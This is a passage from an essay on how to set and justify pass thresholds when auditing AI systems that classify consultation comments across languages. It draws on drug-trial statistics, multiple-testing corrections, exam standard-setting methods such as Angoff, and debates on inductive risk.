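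That remaining conflict is about which harm to prevent. The margin limits how many more Swahili speakers than English speakers the system misreads. The comparison with translators keeps a government from replacing them with a less accurate system, however it performs in other languages. A high error ratio suggests that developers have neglected a language, even when errors are rare. The limit on one-way error protects everyone affected by the decision, but it does little for a small group whose comments cannot change the total.

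### Combining the criteria

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a trial measures several outcomes. The FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints describes one approach for migraine drugs, which counts a drug as effective only if it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. This rule needs no statistical correction, since a drug that does nothing for one of the two still has only the usual small chance of passing. However, it also makes effective drugs fail more often. A trial with 80% power for each of two independent outcomes has only 64% power for both. The agency rejects loosening the significance level to compensate and instead recommends a larger trial, with about 90% power for each outcome.

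If each of the four grounds had 80% power and they were independent, an audit that required all four would have about 41% power. The actual power would be higher because all four depend on the same errors. A bigger problem is that no language in the example passes all four, so every comment would go to human readers. That includes the Swahili comments, which the system reads slightly better than a single translator does.

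The opposite rule accepts a language that passes on any ground. The FDA allows this for some conditions, such as burns, where either faster healing or less scarring would be worthwhile, but it requires a correction for the extra chances of success. Without the correction, a 2.5% risk of a false success on each outcome becomes an overall risk of about 5% for two independent outcomes and 22% for ten. If a language could pass on any of four independent grounds, each tested at the 5% level, an unacceptable language would have up to a 19% chance of passing. An organisation could also pick whichever ground suited each language. In the example, it could accept Spanish on the margin, Swahili on the comparison with translators, and English on the comparison with English, which it passes automatically.

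A trial can also merge several outcomes into one, for example by counting deaths, heart attacks and strokes together. If an auditor likewise averaged the four criteria into a single score, Swahili's small lead over its translator could offset its gap to English, and readers of the score would not know the gap existed.

The best of these rules seems to be an absolute limit combined with one relative test. Omar and colleagues similarly require a minimum level of human agreement before comparing a model with people. An auditor could require evidence that the error rate is below 10% in every language, including English, and that no language is 5 or more percentage points worse than English. The one-sided 95% upper bounds on the error rates are 6.8% for English, 8.0% for Spanish and 11.4% for Swahili. English and Spanish would pass, and Swahili would be inconclusive on both tests. Without the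 absolute limit, a system could pass by reading every language equally badly. The relative test keeps developers from leaving one language far behind the others.

The other two grounds still have uses. The auditor should check one-way error once for the whole consultation, because shifts in different languages add up. The comparison with translators helps decide who should read the comments in a language that does not pass. Whoever sets the threshold still has to choose the 10% and the 5 points and defend using this pair of tests.

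### Testing many languages at once

Suppose an organisation will release a system only if it passes in all ten of its languages. If the system is unacceptable in even one language, it has at most a 5% chance of passing in that language, and therefore at most a 5% chance of being wrongly released.

However, acceptable systems will rarely pass. If the test has 80% power in each language and the results are independent, an acceptable system has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing in all ten languages. With 70 languages, the chance is practically zero.

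If the auditor compares all ten languages with the same English sample, the results are correlated. An unusually good English result makes it harder for every language to pass, and an unusually bad one makes it easier. If the samples and true error rates are equal, this correlation raises the chance that all ten pass to about 38%. Larger samples raise it more. For a system that misreads 5% of comments in every language, tested against a 5-point margin, 235 comments per language give each language an 80% chance of passing. About 510 per language give at least an 80% chance that all ten pass, and 70 languages need about 730 each for the same chance. An auditor could collect that many comments in Spanish, but could hardly do so in a language with only a handful of qualified readers.

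The alternative is to admit each language when it passes, so that Spanish can be admitted before Swahili. False passes then increase with the number of languages tested. If the system's true gap to English were exactly 5 points in each of 70 languages, 3 or 4 of them would pass by chance at the 5% level. That is the worst case, because languages with larger gaps pass less often and languages with smaller gaps should pass.

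Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, warn that researchers often overlook the risk of false findings across many tests when they count the languages in which a result is significant. With 100 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.4%. When tests share data, false findings tend to occur together, which lowers that chance somewhat. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that the six pairwise tests among four equally good models would produce at least one false finding up to 26% of the time if the tests were independent. In its simulation, where all models answered the same questions, the figure was about 19%. In a language audit, sharing the English sample makes false passes cluster but does not reduce their average number.

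Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure, which limits the chance of even one false finding:

1. Sort the p-values of the N languages from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Only the languages before it pass.

In a reanalysis of a published comparison of two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, counting every p-value below 0.05 gave 11 languages in which the programs differed, while Holm's correction left 6. For an audit of 70 languages, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0007. A language that needs 235 comments for an uncorrected test would need about 620 to have the same chance of meeting that requirement.

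They also describe a test for claims such as "at least 60 of the 70 languages are acceptable", which can support the claim without identifying the 60. A developer might use the result to measure progress, but it would not help a Swahili speaker who wants to know whether Swahili is one of them.

An auditor needs to correct for the number of languages only when claiming that the system is acceptable in every language on a list. Decisions about single languages need no correction, because each language's speakers face the same 5% risk of a false pass however many other languages the auditor tests. An auditor who makes no correction should report how many false passes to expect at worst.

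### Languages with very few comments

The usual formula for sampling error is unreliable in small tests. When a system gets every item right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which standard software can calculate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact but usually wider than necessary.

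If the system makes no errors in the sample, the auditor can estimate an upper limit on its error rate with the rule of three, which medical researchers use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients has a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its true frequency is about 3/n. With no errors in 60 comments, the auditor can therefore conclude only that the error rate is below about 5%. A system with a 4% error rate would produce the same result about one time in 12.

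The next table shows what is required to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's error rate is below 10%. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true error rate of 5% meets the requirement.

| Comments tested | Most errors allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 21% |
| 60 | 1 | 19% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% |
| 400 | 29 | 98% |

With 60 comments, a system that does twice as well as the limit requires will still fail to meet it four times out of five. Results for most small languages would therefore be inconclusive even if the system read those languages well.

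Small test samples are often easy to work around in a consultation. If only 60 people wrote in a language, the people who set the reference labels for the test have already read every comment, so the organisation can use their labels instead of the system for that language. Small samples become an obstacle when the system will go on to process thousands of comments in a language for which the auditor can find only a few dozen to test.

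### Borrowing evidence from related languages

An auditor with little data on one language may want to use results from similar ones. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The language's own error rate moves towards the average of its group, and it moves further when its own sample is small:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the language's own rate, and τ is the typical difference between a language's true rate and the group average. Suppose a group of related languages averages 6% errors with a τ of 3 points, and the system misreads 9 of 60 comments (15%) in one of them. The standard error is 4.6 points, so w is 0.30 and the pooled rate is 8.7%. If the system had misread 60 of 400 comments, also 15%, the pooled rate would be 12.6%. With the smaller sample, the language appears to fall under a 10% limit mainly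 because the system does well in other languages.

Statisticians have long used pooling in other fields. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes its use in estimating, for example, adult skills in counties with too few survey respondents. It also notes that the usual methods are limited because one measure of spread, like τ here, determines how strongly every area moves towards the centre. A language that really is an exception therefore gets the same treatment as the rest.

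Pooling can also settle inconclusive results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a stopping rule for tests of language models, reports an analysis in which three of nine comparisons were undecided when treated separately, but all nine showed a negligible effect after pooling. Pooling is reasonable if the nine comparisons are variations on one question. It is harder to defend when the undecided cases are languages, because assuming that a language resembles the others would harm its speakers if it doesn't.

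Averaged across models, scores tend to be similar for related languages, but a particular model's scores may not be. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Features such as script, language family and the amount of available text explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge and comprehension questions, and 92% on reasoning. But particular models also had strengths and weaknesses in particular languages that none of the measured features explained. These were typically about 5 points, which is the whole margin in the invented consultation.

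*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Language features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in individual languages. Predicting a model's accuracy in a left-out language from the other languages gave an error of about 6 points. Adding results from ten problem templates in the left-out language reduced the error to 4.2 points. Some predictions were far off, and several large models scored much lower than expected in Estonian.

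Both studies used questions with known answers, so their figures may not carry over to opinions, but they still suggest how to treat untested languages. The auditor can use predictions to choose which languages to test first, and ten or twenty comments can expose a serious problem early. But a prediction with an error of 6 points cannot show that a gap is under 5, so the report should list a language that has only a prediction as untested, even if it is related to a language that passed.

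*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge of dialogue quality whose developers built it for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The paper recommends checking a judge against human ratings in every language where it will be used, at least on a small sample.

### Dialects and mixed-language comments

Even a pass in one language may not cover everyone who speaks it. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), speakers rewrote 400 test items from standard Vietnamese into six regional varieties. Ten models averaged 6.2 and 4.7 points lower in two varieties from central Vietnam than in standard Vietnamese, but slightly higher in the northern variety, which is close to the standard. One of the four tasks, naming the emotion in a social-media post, resembles reading opinions. On that task, the models'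 average fell from 41% in standard Vietnamese to about 35% in the two central varieties.

Most of the models were small, and all are now old. GPT-4o, the strongest, lost at most 2 points in any variety. Reviewers rated the meaning as fully preserved only 72% of the time, so some of the drop may also come from the rewriting. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* is still good evidence that an auditor cannot infer a result for central Vietnam from a test in standard Vietnamese.

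French shows the same pattern. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested 111 models on regional idioms. About 66% did significantly better on idioms from France and 9% on idioms from Quebec. Nobody gave the same test to people, so we can't rule out that the Quebec idioms are harder.

The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing test comments from the people who took part, recording where they live, and naming the tested varieties next to the verdict. If a variety has enough speakers to affect the result, it needs its own sample.

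Comments that mix languages are easier to overlook. Many Kenyans switch between Swahili and English within a sentence, and a program that sorts comments by language may file these comments under either one. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 Swahili comments in the invented consultation are mixed, and that the system misreads 25% of them but only 5% of the rest. The overall rate is still 9%, so a reader of the audit would wrongly conclude that the system is moderately weak in all Swahili. A parallel test set would miss the problem because professional translators don't mix English into their Swahili. The auditor should decide before the test how to classify mixed comments, and score them separately if there are enough.

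### What follows from each verdict

A verdict is useful only if people know beforehand what action will follow from it. In Isager and Fitzgerald's example of a sales experiment, the company decides what it will do before it sees any data. It will ban a sales tactic that loses more than $10,000 a month per branch, require one that gains more than that, and let branches choose if the effect lies in between. If the data support none of these conclusions, it will keep collecting.

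An audit can likewise use the verdicts "pass", "fail" and "not shown". In a public report, "not shown" is better than "inconclusive" because it makes clear that the system has not yet met the standard.

Once the system passes in a language, it may process comments on its own, but only for the language varieties and kind of comment the auditor tested. People should still read a small random sample, since later comments may differ from those in the test.

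After a fail, the organisation should have people process the comments or test another system. It should not drop the language, which in the example would turn a majority in favour into a minority. A single Swahili translator would do no better than the system, but the organisation can compare their results. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 172 of the 1,000 comments. A second translator could read and settle only those, which would leave about 26 errors. This would take 1,172 readings, instead of the 3,000 that a panel of three would need. More errors would remain if people and the system make some of the same mistakes.

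"Not shown" is the hardest verdict to act on, and for many languages it will be the most common. If the decision can wait and a larger test could settle the matter, the obvious response is to collect more data. A larger test was not possible for Swahili, because detecting a true gap of 4 points would take about 8,000 comments and the consultation received 1,000. In such cases the organisation should treat the language as it would after a fail, because otherwise the languages with the least evidence would get the least protection.

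Publishing the result with a warning is acceptable when no decision depends on the figure and the alternative is to publish nothing about those speakers. The warning has to be specific. For example, it could say that the system misread 9% of Swahili test comments, mostly by mistaking support for opposition, so true support among Swahili speakers is probably higher than the reported 64%. A general warning that "results in some languages may be less accurate" gives readers almost no useful information.

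### When to test again

A new model version needs a new test, even if the developer reports that it is better overall. The 5-point quirks that Uppadhyay and colleagues found are specific to particular models, so a version with fewer errors on average can still be worse in Swahili. Some providers update a model without changing its name, so an organisation should fix the exact version in its contract if it can.

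Changing the prompt can also change whether a system passes. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets when the prompt included a few worked examples, but on only 12 when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The verdicts varied even more between datasets, so a new topic is at least as strong a reason to retest. A system that accurately interprets comments about a dam may misread comments about divorce, where people are more likely to hint. The task also changes with new categories, different participants or a switch from written comments to transcribed speech.

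These retests differ greatly in how much human work they need. After a change of model or prompt, the auditor can run the old test comments again and compare the new labels with the existing reference labels. This takes no further human work, so there is little reason to skip it. The auditor should again look at the direction of the errors as well as their number. The test comments must stay secret, and the auditor should regularly replace some of them, because a developer who has seen them can tune the system to pass.

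A new topic needs new comments and reference labels in every language, which is the expensive part of an audit. An organisation that runs many consultations could save money by first retesting the languages that passed by the smallest margins, and by having people process the comments in each language until its new test is complete.

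## Procedures for choosing the number

Pass thresholds are still usually round numbers. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well language models judge the values expressed in a text. For the study, native speakers of 14 languages labelled answers to political and moral questions as appropriate or inappropriate. To check these annotators, the researchers included "anchor" samples that three language models had all judged inappropriate. They accepted an annotator's work if the annotator flagged more than 95% of the anchors. With 50 to 70 anchors per language, an annotator could miss at most two or three.

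According to Chen and colleagues, passing shows "to some extent" that the speaker can spot problems with values. They give no reason for choosing 95% over 90% or 99%. An annotator who flagged every answer would score 100%, and one who disagreed with the models for good local reasons could fail. The threshold probably did little harm, because two people labelled each answer and a third settled their disagreements.

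Borrowing a number from elsewhere is only slightly better. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) accepts an AI judge with an F1 score above 0.70 because this indicates "moderate agreement" for most everyday tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) traces the most common labels for kappa, such as "substantial" above 0.61, to behavioural science with human raters, and finds they have no special authority in AI evaluation. Riesthuis and Cribbie examined 60 cases in which psychologists had set the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The psychologists gave no justification in 29% of cases and took an effect size from earlier research in another 25%, but the typical size of an effect doesn't establish how large it must be to matter.

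### How examination boards set a pass mark

Examination boards have long had to decide how many correct answers someone needs to practise as a nurse or doctor. They call this standard setting. *Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods used in medical schools, quotes a definition of it as "the process of deciding what is good enough". Zieky and Perie (2006), in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, warn that there is no true pass mark that even a perfect panel could discover. A good procedure can still produce a judgement that others can follow and challenge.

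The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, from 1971:

1. A panel agrees on what a barely acceptable candidate knows and can do.
2. For each question, every panellist estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly.
3. The panellists compare estimates. Those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and anyone may revise.
4. The organisers add up each panellist's estimates and average the totals to get the pass mark.

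If a panellist's estimates for a three-question exam are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, that panellist's pass mark is 1.8 out of 3.

The bookmark method requires fewer judgements. The organisers arrange the questions from easiest to hardest, and each panellist places a marker where a barely acceptable candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below 67%. A statistical model then converts the marker's position into a score. The 67% is a convention. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) cites research that favours 67% under one model and 50% under another. The same marker gives a higher pass mark at 67% than at 50%.

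An auditor could rank real misreadings from most to least common among human translators, and ask each panellist to mark the first one that a barely acceptable system must not make. This would be quick, but it assumes that the most common mistakes are also the most forgivable. Many translators might miss a polite refusal, but missing it would still reverse what the person said.

In the contrasting-groups method, panellists judge people instead of questions. They look at candidates' work without seeing the scores and sort the candidates into qualified and unqualified groups. The usual pass mark is the score at which half of the candidates were judged qualified. Zieky and Perie prefer this method when panellists can observe real work, and suggest aiming for at least 100 candidates in each group.

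*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment banking tasks, collected 172 ratings from 21 bankers on work by two AI models. Work counted as acceptable if it needed light edits at most. The paper set the pass mark at a score of 0.8, and work above that mark was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work below it.

For an audit, panellists could review batches of comments with the labels that various systems gave them, and judge whether the labels in each batch are a fair record of the comments. They would need to see the original comments, because a reader who sees only the labels cannot tell when one is wrong.

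### An invented panel

The Angoff method needs some changes before an auditor can use it. Exam panellists have taught students and can picture a weak one, but nobody has experience of a "barely acceptable" AI system. Asking panellists which mistakes to allow is therefore more sensible than asking them to predict which mistakes such a system would make. The mistakes should be real and come from a system other than the one under test, so that nobody can fit the threshold to the tested system's results.

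Suppose the government runs an older system on 400 practice comments in Swahili before the hypothetical consultation, and the system misreads 60 (15%). The auditor picks ten of the 60 at random. Five Swahili speakers decide whether a barely acceptable system should be allowed to make each mistake. They then discuss their answers and decide again.

| Comment and the older system's mistake | Panellists allowing it at first | After discussion |
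|---|---|---|
| "Fine, once they have repaired the road", read as opposition | 5 | 5 |
| A proverb known mainly in one district, read as support | 5 | 5 |
| Praise for the electricity, then a stronger fear of floods, read as support | 4 | 4 |
| Sarcastic praise, read as support | 4 | 3 |
| An objection that uses a local nickname for the dam, read as support | 3 | 4 |
| An objection that mixes Swahili and English, read as support | 2 | 2 |
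| Support with a complaint about the ministry, read as opposition | 2 | 1 |
| A polite refusal, read as support | 2 | 1 |
| "I am not against it", read as opposition | 0 | 0 |
| "I do not want this dam", read as support | 0 | 0 |

At first the panellists allowed 8, 6, 6, 5 and 2 of the ten mistakes. After discussion they allowed 7, 5, 5, 5 and 3, an average of 5. A barely acceptable system may therefore make half of the older system's 60 mistakes, or 30 in 400, which sets the limit at an error rate of 7.5%.

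This calculation assumes that a barely acceptable system correctly reads every comment the older system read correctly, so the older system needs to have made a fair number of mistakes. If it had misread only 20 comments, the panel could not have set a limit above 5%, even by allowing every mistake.

The 7.5% limit is also imprecise. The strictest panellist would have set it at 4.5% and the most lenient at 10.5%. If the five panellists are a random sample of suitable people, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 5% to 10%. That interval does not include the variation due to which ten misreadings the auditor happened to draw.

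All five panellists agreed that a system should not read "I do not want this dam" as support, but reducing their answers to one number also discards that agreement. A system could make 30 such mistakes and stay within the limit. The auditor should set a separate, much lower limit for the kinds of mistake that every panellist rejected.

### How far panels disagree

Real panels vary about as much as in the invented example. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) compared nine schools that had each set a pass mark for the same 49 multiple-choice questions. Their students performed at similar levels, but four schools set the pass mark at 50%, one at 55% and four at 60%. The schools used different methods, or different versions of the Angoff method. One school's panel gave 39 of the 49 questions the same estimate of 50%.

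At four schools that used versions of the Angoff method, 28 panellists set individual pass marks that averaged 55.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. With that much variation, the average of five panellists' marks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the average of 15 has one of about 1.9.

The panellists also expected too much of weak students on hard questions and too little on easy ones. Some of this may come from the comparison, since Ward and colleagues knew how the students had done as a whole but not how the borderline ones had done. Panellists who knew the curriculum well set lower pass marks than the others (a median of 55% against 60%), though this is weak evidence because the less knowledgeable group had only eight people. Translators who know how hard Swahili comments are to read might also be more forgiving than the people who wrote them.

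Discussion can change the pass mark a lot. In a study of Korea's medical licensing exam, *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, panellists answered yes or no for each of 320 questions, much as the invented panel did. Over five rounds, their pass mark fell from 67.8% to 61.9%. The panel also tried the Hofstee method, in which panellists name the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the organisers look for a compromise that fits the actual scores. This gave a pass mark of 65.0% from the answers panellists submitted before the exercise began, and 63.8% after the second round.

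An auditor should be wary of the Hofstee method because it would let a panel choose a threshold based partly on how many languages it wanted to pass. Cizek and colleagues quote a professional standard for licensing exams that forbids adjusting the pass mark to control how many people pass.

Practice brings panellists' estimates closer together. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study of Korean nursing exams, panellists' first estimates differed widely (a standard deviation above 20 points) on 36 questions in the first mock exam but on only 3 in the second. Closer agreement makes the average more stable, though panellists can also converge on a poor standard.

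*Angoff anchor statements* points out that panellists may disagree because they picture different borderline candidates, and that a small change in wording, such as "should" instead of "would", can lead them to answer different questions. Audit panel organisers should therefore write down what "barely acceptable" means, including what the government will do with the labels, before anyone looks at a misreading.

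Adding panellists makes the pass mark more precise, up to a point. *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) simulated 4,900 panels and found that about 15 people with mixed expertise gave the most precise results, unless the test had very few questions. A second round of judgements added almost nothing when the panellists saw no test data. The paper also cites a much higher estimate, that at least 87 panellists are needed to be 95% sure that the pass mark is within one question of the right one.

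The simulation had to assume that a true pass mark exists, and that strict and lenient panellists balance out on average. It therefore shows how quickly random disagreement averages out, but it cannot detect a whole panel that is too lenient. Many languages in an audit will also not have 15 speakers with the time to serve on a panel.

Separate panels for each language can also create a problem if, for example, the Spanish panel is strict and the Swahili panel lenient. The system would then have to meet different standards for reasons unrelated to either language. Zieky and Perie describe the same problem with school tests, where different groups set the pass marks for different grades, and advise linking the grades. An auditor could link languages by having every panel judge some of the same misreadings in translation, then adjusting for how strict each panel was on them.

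### Thresholds from the cost of each mistake

Another way to get a threshold is to put a price on the two possible mistakes. Suppose that people will read a language's comments if the system fails. Let h be the error rate of that human reading, k its extra cost per comment, and L the harm done by one misread comment, in the same currency as k. A system with error rate e causes harm of e × L per comment, while human reading costs h × L + k. The two are equal when:

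e* = h + k / L

If the true error rate e is below e*, the system is worth accepting, and rejecting it (a false fail) forgoes a net benefit of (e* − e) × L per comment. If e is above e*, accepting the system (a false pass) causes a net loss of (e − e*) × L per comment.

If Swahili failed in the invented consultation, the two-translator procedure described earlier would take 1,172 readings for the 1,000 Swahili comments and leave about 26 errors, so h is 2.6%. At an invented price of $5 per reading, the procedure would cost $5,860, so k is $5.86. If the government values avoiding one misreading at $80, then e* is 2.6% + 5.86/80, or 9.9%, and a system with a true error rate of 9% is barely worth accepting.

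Choosing the $80 is difficult because the result depends heavily on it. At $160 per misreading the limit falls to 6.3%, and at $40 it rises to 17.3%. It may be easier to calculate what each correction would cost and decide whether it is worth that much. Human reading would correct about 64 of the system's 90 Swahili errors for $5,860, or roughly $92 each. A government that accepts the system has decided that correcting a misread comment isn't worth $92, and it can say so publicly and give its reasons.

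The error limit also depends heavily on what happens after a system fails. If the government would drop the Swahili comments, the formula gives a limit of 50%. Misreading a comment takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, while dropping it only takes the vote away, so dropping every comment shifts the balance as much as misreading half of them. A 50% limit is absurd because it rests on the plan to drop the comments.

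The auditor never knows the true error rate, so the costs also determine how sure to be before accepting a language. In the contrasting-groups method, Zieky and Perie move the pass mark according to which mistake is worse. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, they set it where 67% of candidates are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, at 75%. Applied to an audit, the rule is to accept a language when:

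probability that the error rate is acceptable > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate. With 36 errors in 400 Swahili comments and no other information about the system, the chance that its true error rate is below 10% is roughly 75%. The system should then pass for Swahili if a false pass is less than three times as bad as a false fail. Requiring the conventional 95% confidence implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad (0.95 divided by 0.05), which few people who use the convention have probably considered.

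This version of the calculation treats every false pass as equally bad, whether the true error rate is 11% or 30%. It also combines the government's savings and the harm to commenters in a single sum, so whoever chooses L decides how much misreading of other people the savings can justify. An auditor can still use the result to check a panel's figure. If the panel proposes 7.5% and the calculation gives 17%, someone should find out why before using either figure.

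### Safeguards once the number exists

As with equivalence margins, the auditor should publish the threshold before anyone sees the system's results. In 10% of the cases that Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed, researchers had set the smallest meaningful effect after the study, and in another 17% the timing was unclear. A dated entry in a public register would remove doubt about when the threshold was set.

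The entry has to include more than the number, because an auditor who has fixed a limit of 7.5% can still influence the verdict by later choosing the confidence level, the rule for mixed-language comments or the model version. Zieky and Perie give similar advice about a small technical choice, the method of smoothing the data in contrasting groups. They suggest naming the method in advance so that nobody can accuse the organisers of picking the one that gave the result they wanted.

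This conflicts somewhat with ordinary exam practice, in which panellists often see how many candidates would pass under their provisional mark. Zieky and Perie defend the practice as a reality check against impossible standards, such as requiring students to run a mile in three minutes. An audit panel also needs a reality check, but it can get one from the error rates of human translators and older systems.

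Publishing the reasons lets outsiders challenge them. Zieky and Perie recommend keeping records as if someone will later have to reconstruct and defend every step. For the invented panel, the record would include how the organisers chose the five people, the definition of "barely acceptable", the ten misreadings and the votes in both rounds. If officials then changed the 7.5% to 8%, they would have to explain the change separately.

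The report should also show the verdicts under stricter and looser thresholds. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, 53.9% of attempts pass if the cutoff is a score of 75%, 31.7% pass at 85% and 7.4% pass at 95%. The ranking of the agents changes much less, but an audit has to decide whether each system passes. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on building web pages, the success rate falls from 58.2% to 44.9% as the cutoff rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

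The next table gives the verdicts in the invented consultation under four limits. A language passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate is below the limit, and fails if the lower bound is above it.

| Limit on the error rate | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not shown | not shown | fail |
| 7.5% | pass | not shown | not shown |
| 10% | pass | pass | not shown |
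| 12% | pass | pass | pass |

The panel's judgement put the limit somewhere between about 5% and 10%. Swahili does not pass at any limit in that range, so people who disagree about the exact limit can still agree that the test has not shown the system's Swahili to be good enough. Whether Spanish passes depends on the limit, so a larger panel or a larger Spanish test would be worth paying for.

Finally, the threshold needs a review date. Zieky and Perie advise checking whether a pass mark has had the intended benefits after at least one round of use, and periodically after that. For an audit, a review after a year or at the next major consultation seems reasonable. By then the government will know what its human readers cost and which misreadings people complained about, and better systems may have made a 7.5% error rate look too high. Any change should apply only to later audits, and the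 government should announce it before testing the next system.

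## Who should set the threshold

In the invented consultation, the government picked the five Swahili speakers whose judgement produced the 7.5% limit, and it was free to reject their figure. Readers deciding whether to trust a threshold therefore also need to know who had the authority to choose it and what they stood to gain.

Leaving the threshold to measurement experts would be simplest, but philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether experts can settle such questions without relying on their own values.

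### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner's classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

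An auditor who passes Swahili under a 10% limit accepts the hypothesis that the system's true error rate is below 10%, which the test results make only about 75% likely. The auditor cannot decide from statistics alone whether 75% is enough.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. He added that a scientist cannot judge how serious a mistake would be, because people will use the same finding for many purposes. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children. The same problem arises with language models. A developer may sell one model to a company that sorts restaurant reviews and to a government that counts objections to a dam, and the two uses call for different limits on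 error.

Rudner had anticipated the first point. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 75% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 75%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. This answer seems right, though limited.

Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make uncertain choices before they report a probability, and a mistake in any of them can harm someone. One of her examples is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while not counting them makes regulators more likely to allow a dangerous dose.

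The people who set reference labels face the same choice. Suppose that 12 of the 400 Swahili test comments have two defensible readings, and that the labellers chose the reading that makes the system wrong on 6 of them. The system then has 36 errors in total, and the chance that its true error rate is below 10% is about 75%. If the labellers had settled all 12 in the system's favour, it would have 30 errors and the chance would be about 95%, while settling all 12 against it would give 42 errors and a chance of about 35%. An official who sees only the 75% can't tell how much it depends on those 12 labels.

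Isaac Levi suggested in 1960 that scientists could follow their field's fixed standards of evidence instead of their own values. The 95% confidence level is one such standard. It stops an individual auditor from being lenient to a favoured client, but someone still had to choose it, probably without considering cases like AI systems processing Swahili comments.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful in an audit, because an audit usually has an identifiable decision-maker. The auditor can report the error rate with its interval, list the debatable comments, and show how the result would change if those comments were judged the other way. Under Douglas's distinction, the decision-maker's values may influence how much evidence to demand, but they must not replace evidence. For example, a panel may decide that a 9% error rate is tolerable, but it may not record 36 errors as 30 because it likes the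 system.

### Developers and the organisations that use their systems

The developer knows the system best and can test it on thousands of comments at little cost. But it earns money if the system passes, and the people whose comments the system misreads are usually not its customers. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations independent of AI companies. It points out that some companies give outside researchers access but can then choose their own evaluators. It also calls for companies to publish detailed results from their internal tests, which would at least let others apply a stricter threshold to the same data.

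The organisation that commissions the consultation knows things the developer doesn't, such as what will happen if the system fails in a language and how close the vote is likely to be. If it is a public body, voters and courts can hold it responsible. But it saves money on human readers when the system passes, and speakers of a small language have few votes to punish it with.

Such a body may choose a threshold without justifying it. According to Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time*, the Canada Revenue Agency required its chatbot, Charlie, to answer 90% of questions accurately, and counted the project as a success. The agency did not explain why one wrong answer in ten was acceptable. It argued in an internal memo that no generative AI system can be 100% accurate, but that would justify a limit of 80% or 99% equally well. Canada's industry department also chose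 90% for its consultation on AI strategy.

A better argument would have been that a chatbot with 90% accuracy could be a real improvement on the agency's call-centre staff. Earlier audits had found that staff gave wrong information as much as 46% of the time. Of the chatbot users who left feedback, however, only 36.4% were satisfied. The head of the agency has maintained that it isn't liable when taxpayers lose money by acting on wrong information from its staff. If the same applies to the chatbot, taxpayers pay for errors at a rate the agency chose.

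### Translators, speakers and outside experts

Professional translators can recognise a misreading that an engineer would miss, but they may lose work if the system passes. Canada's federal translation bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years as departments turn to AI tools, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The government says the reductions will come through retirements and resignations. A union condemned the plan, warned of a "two-tier system" and argued that francophones suffer when quality drops, because more than 90% of federal translation is from English to French. The union's interest in protecting jobs does not make this argument wrong.

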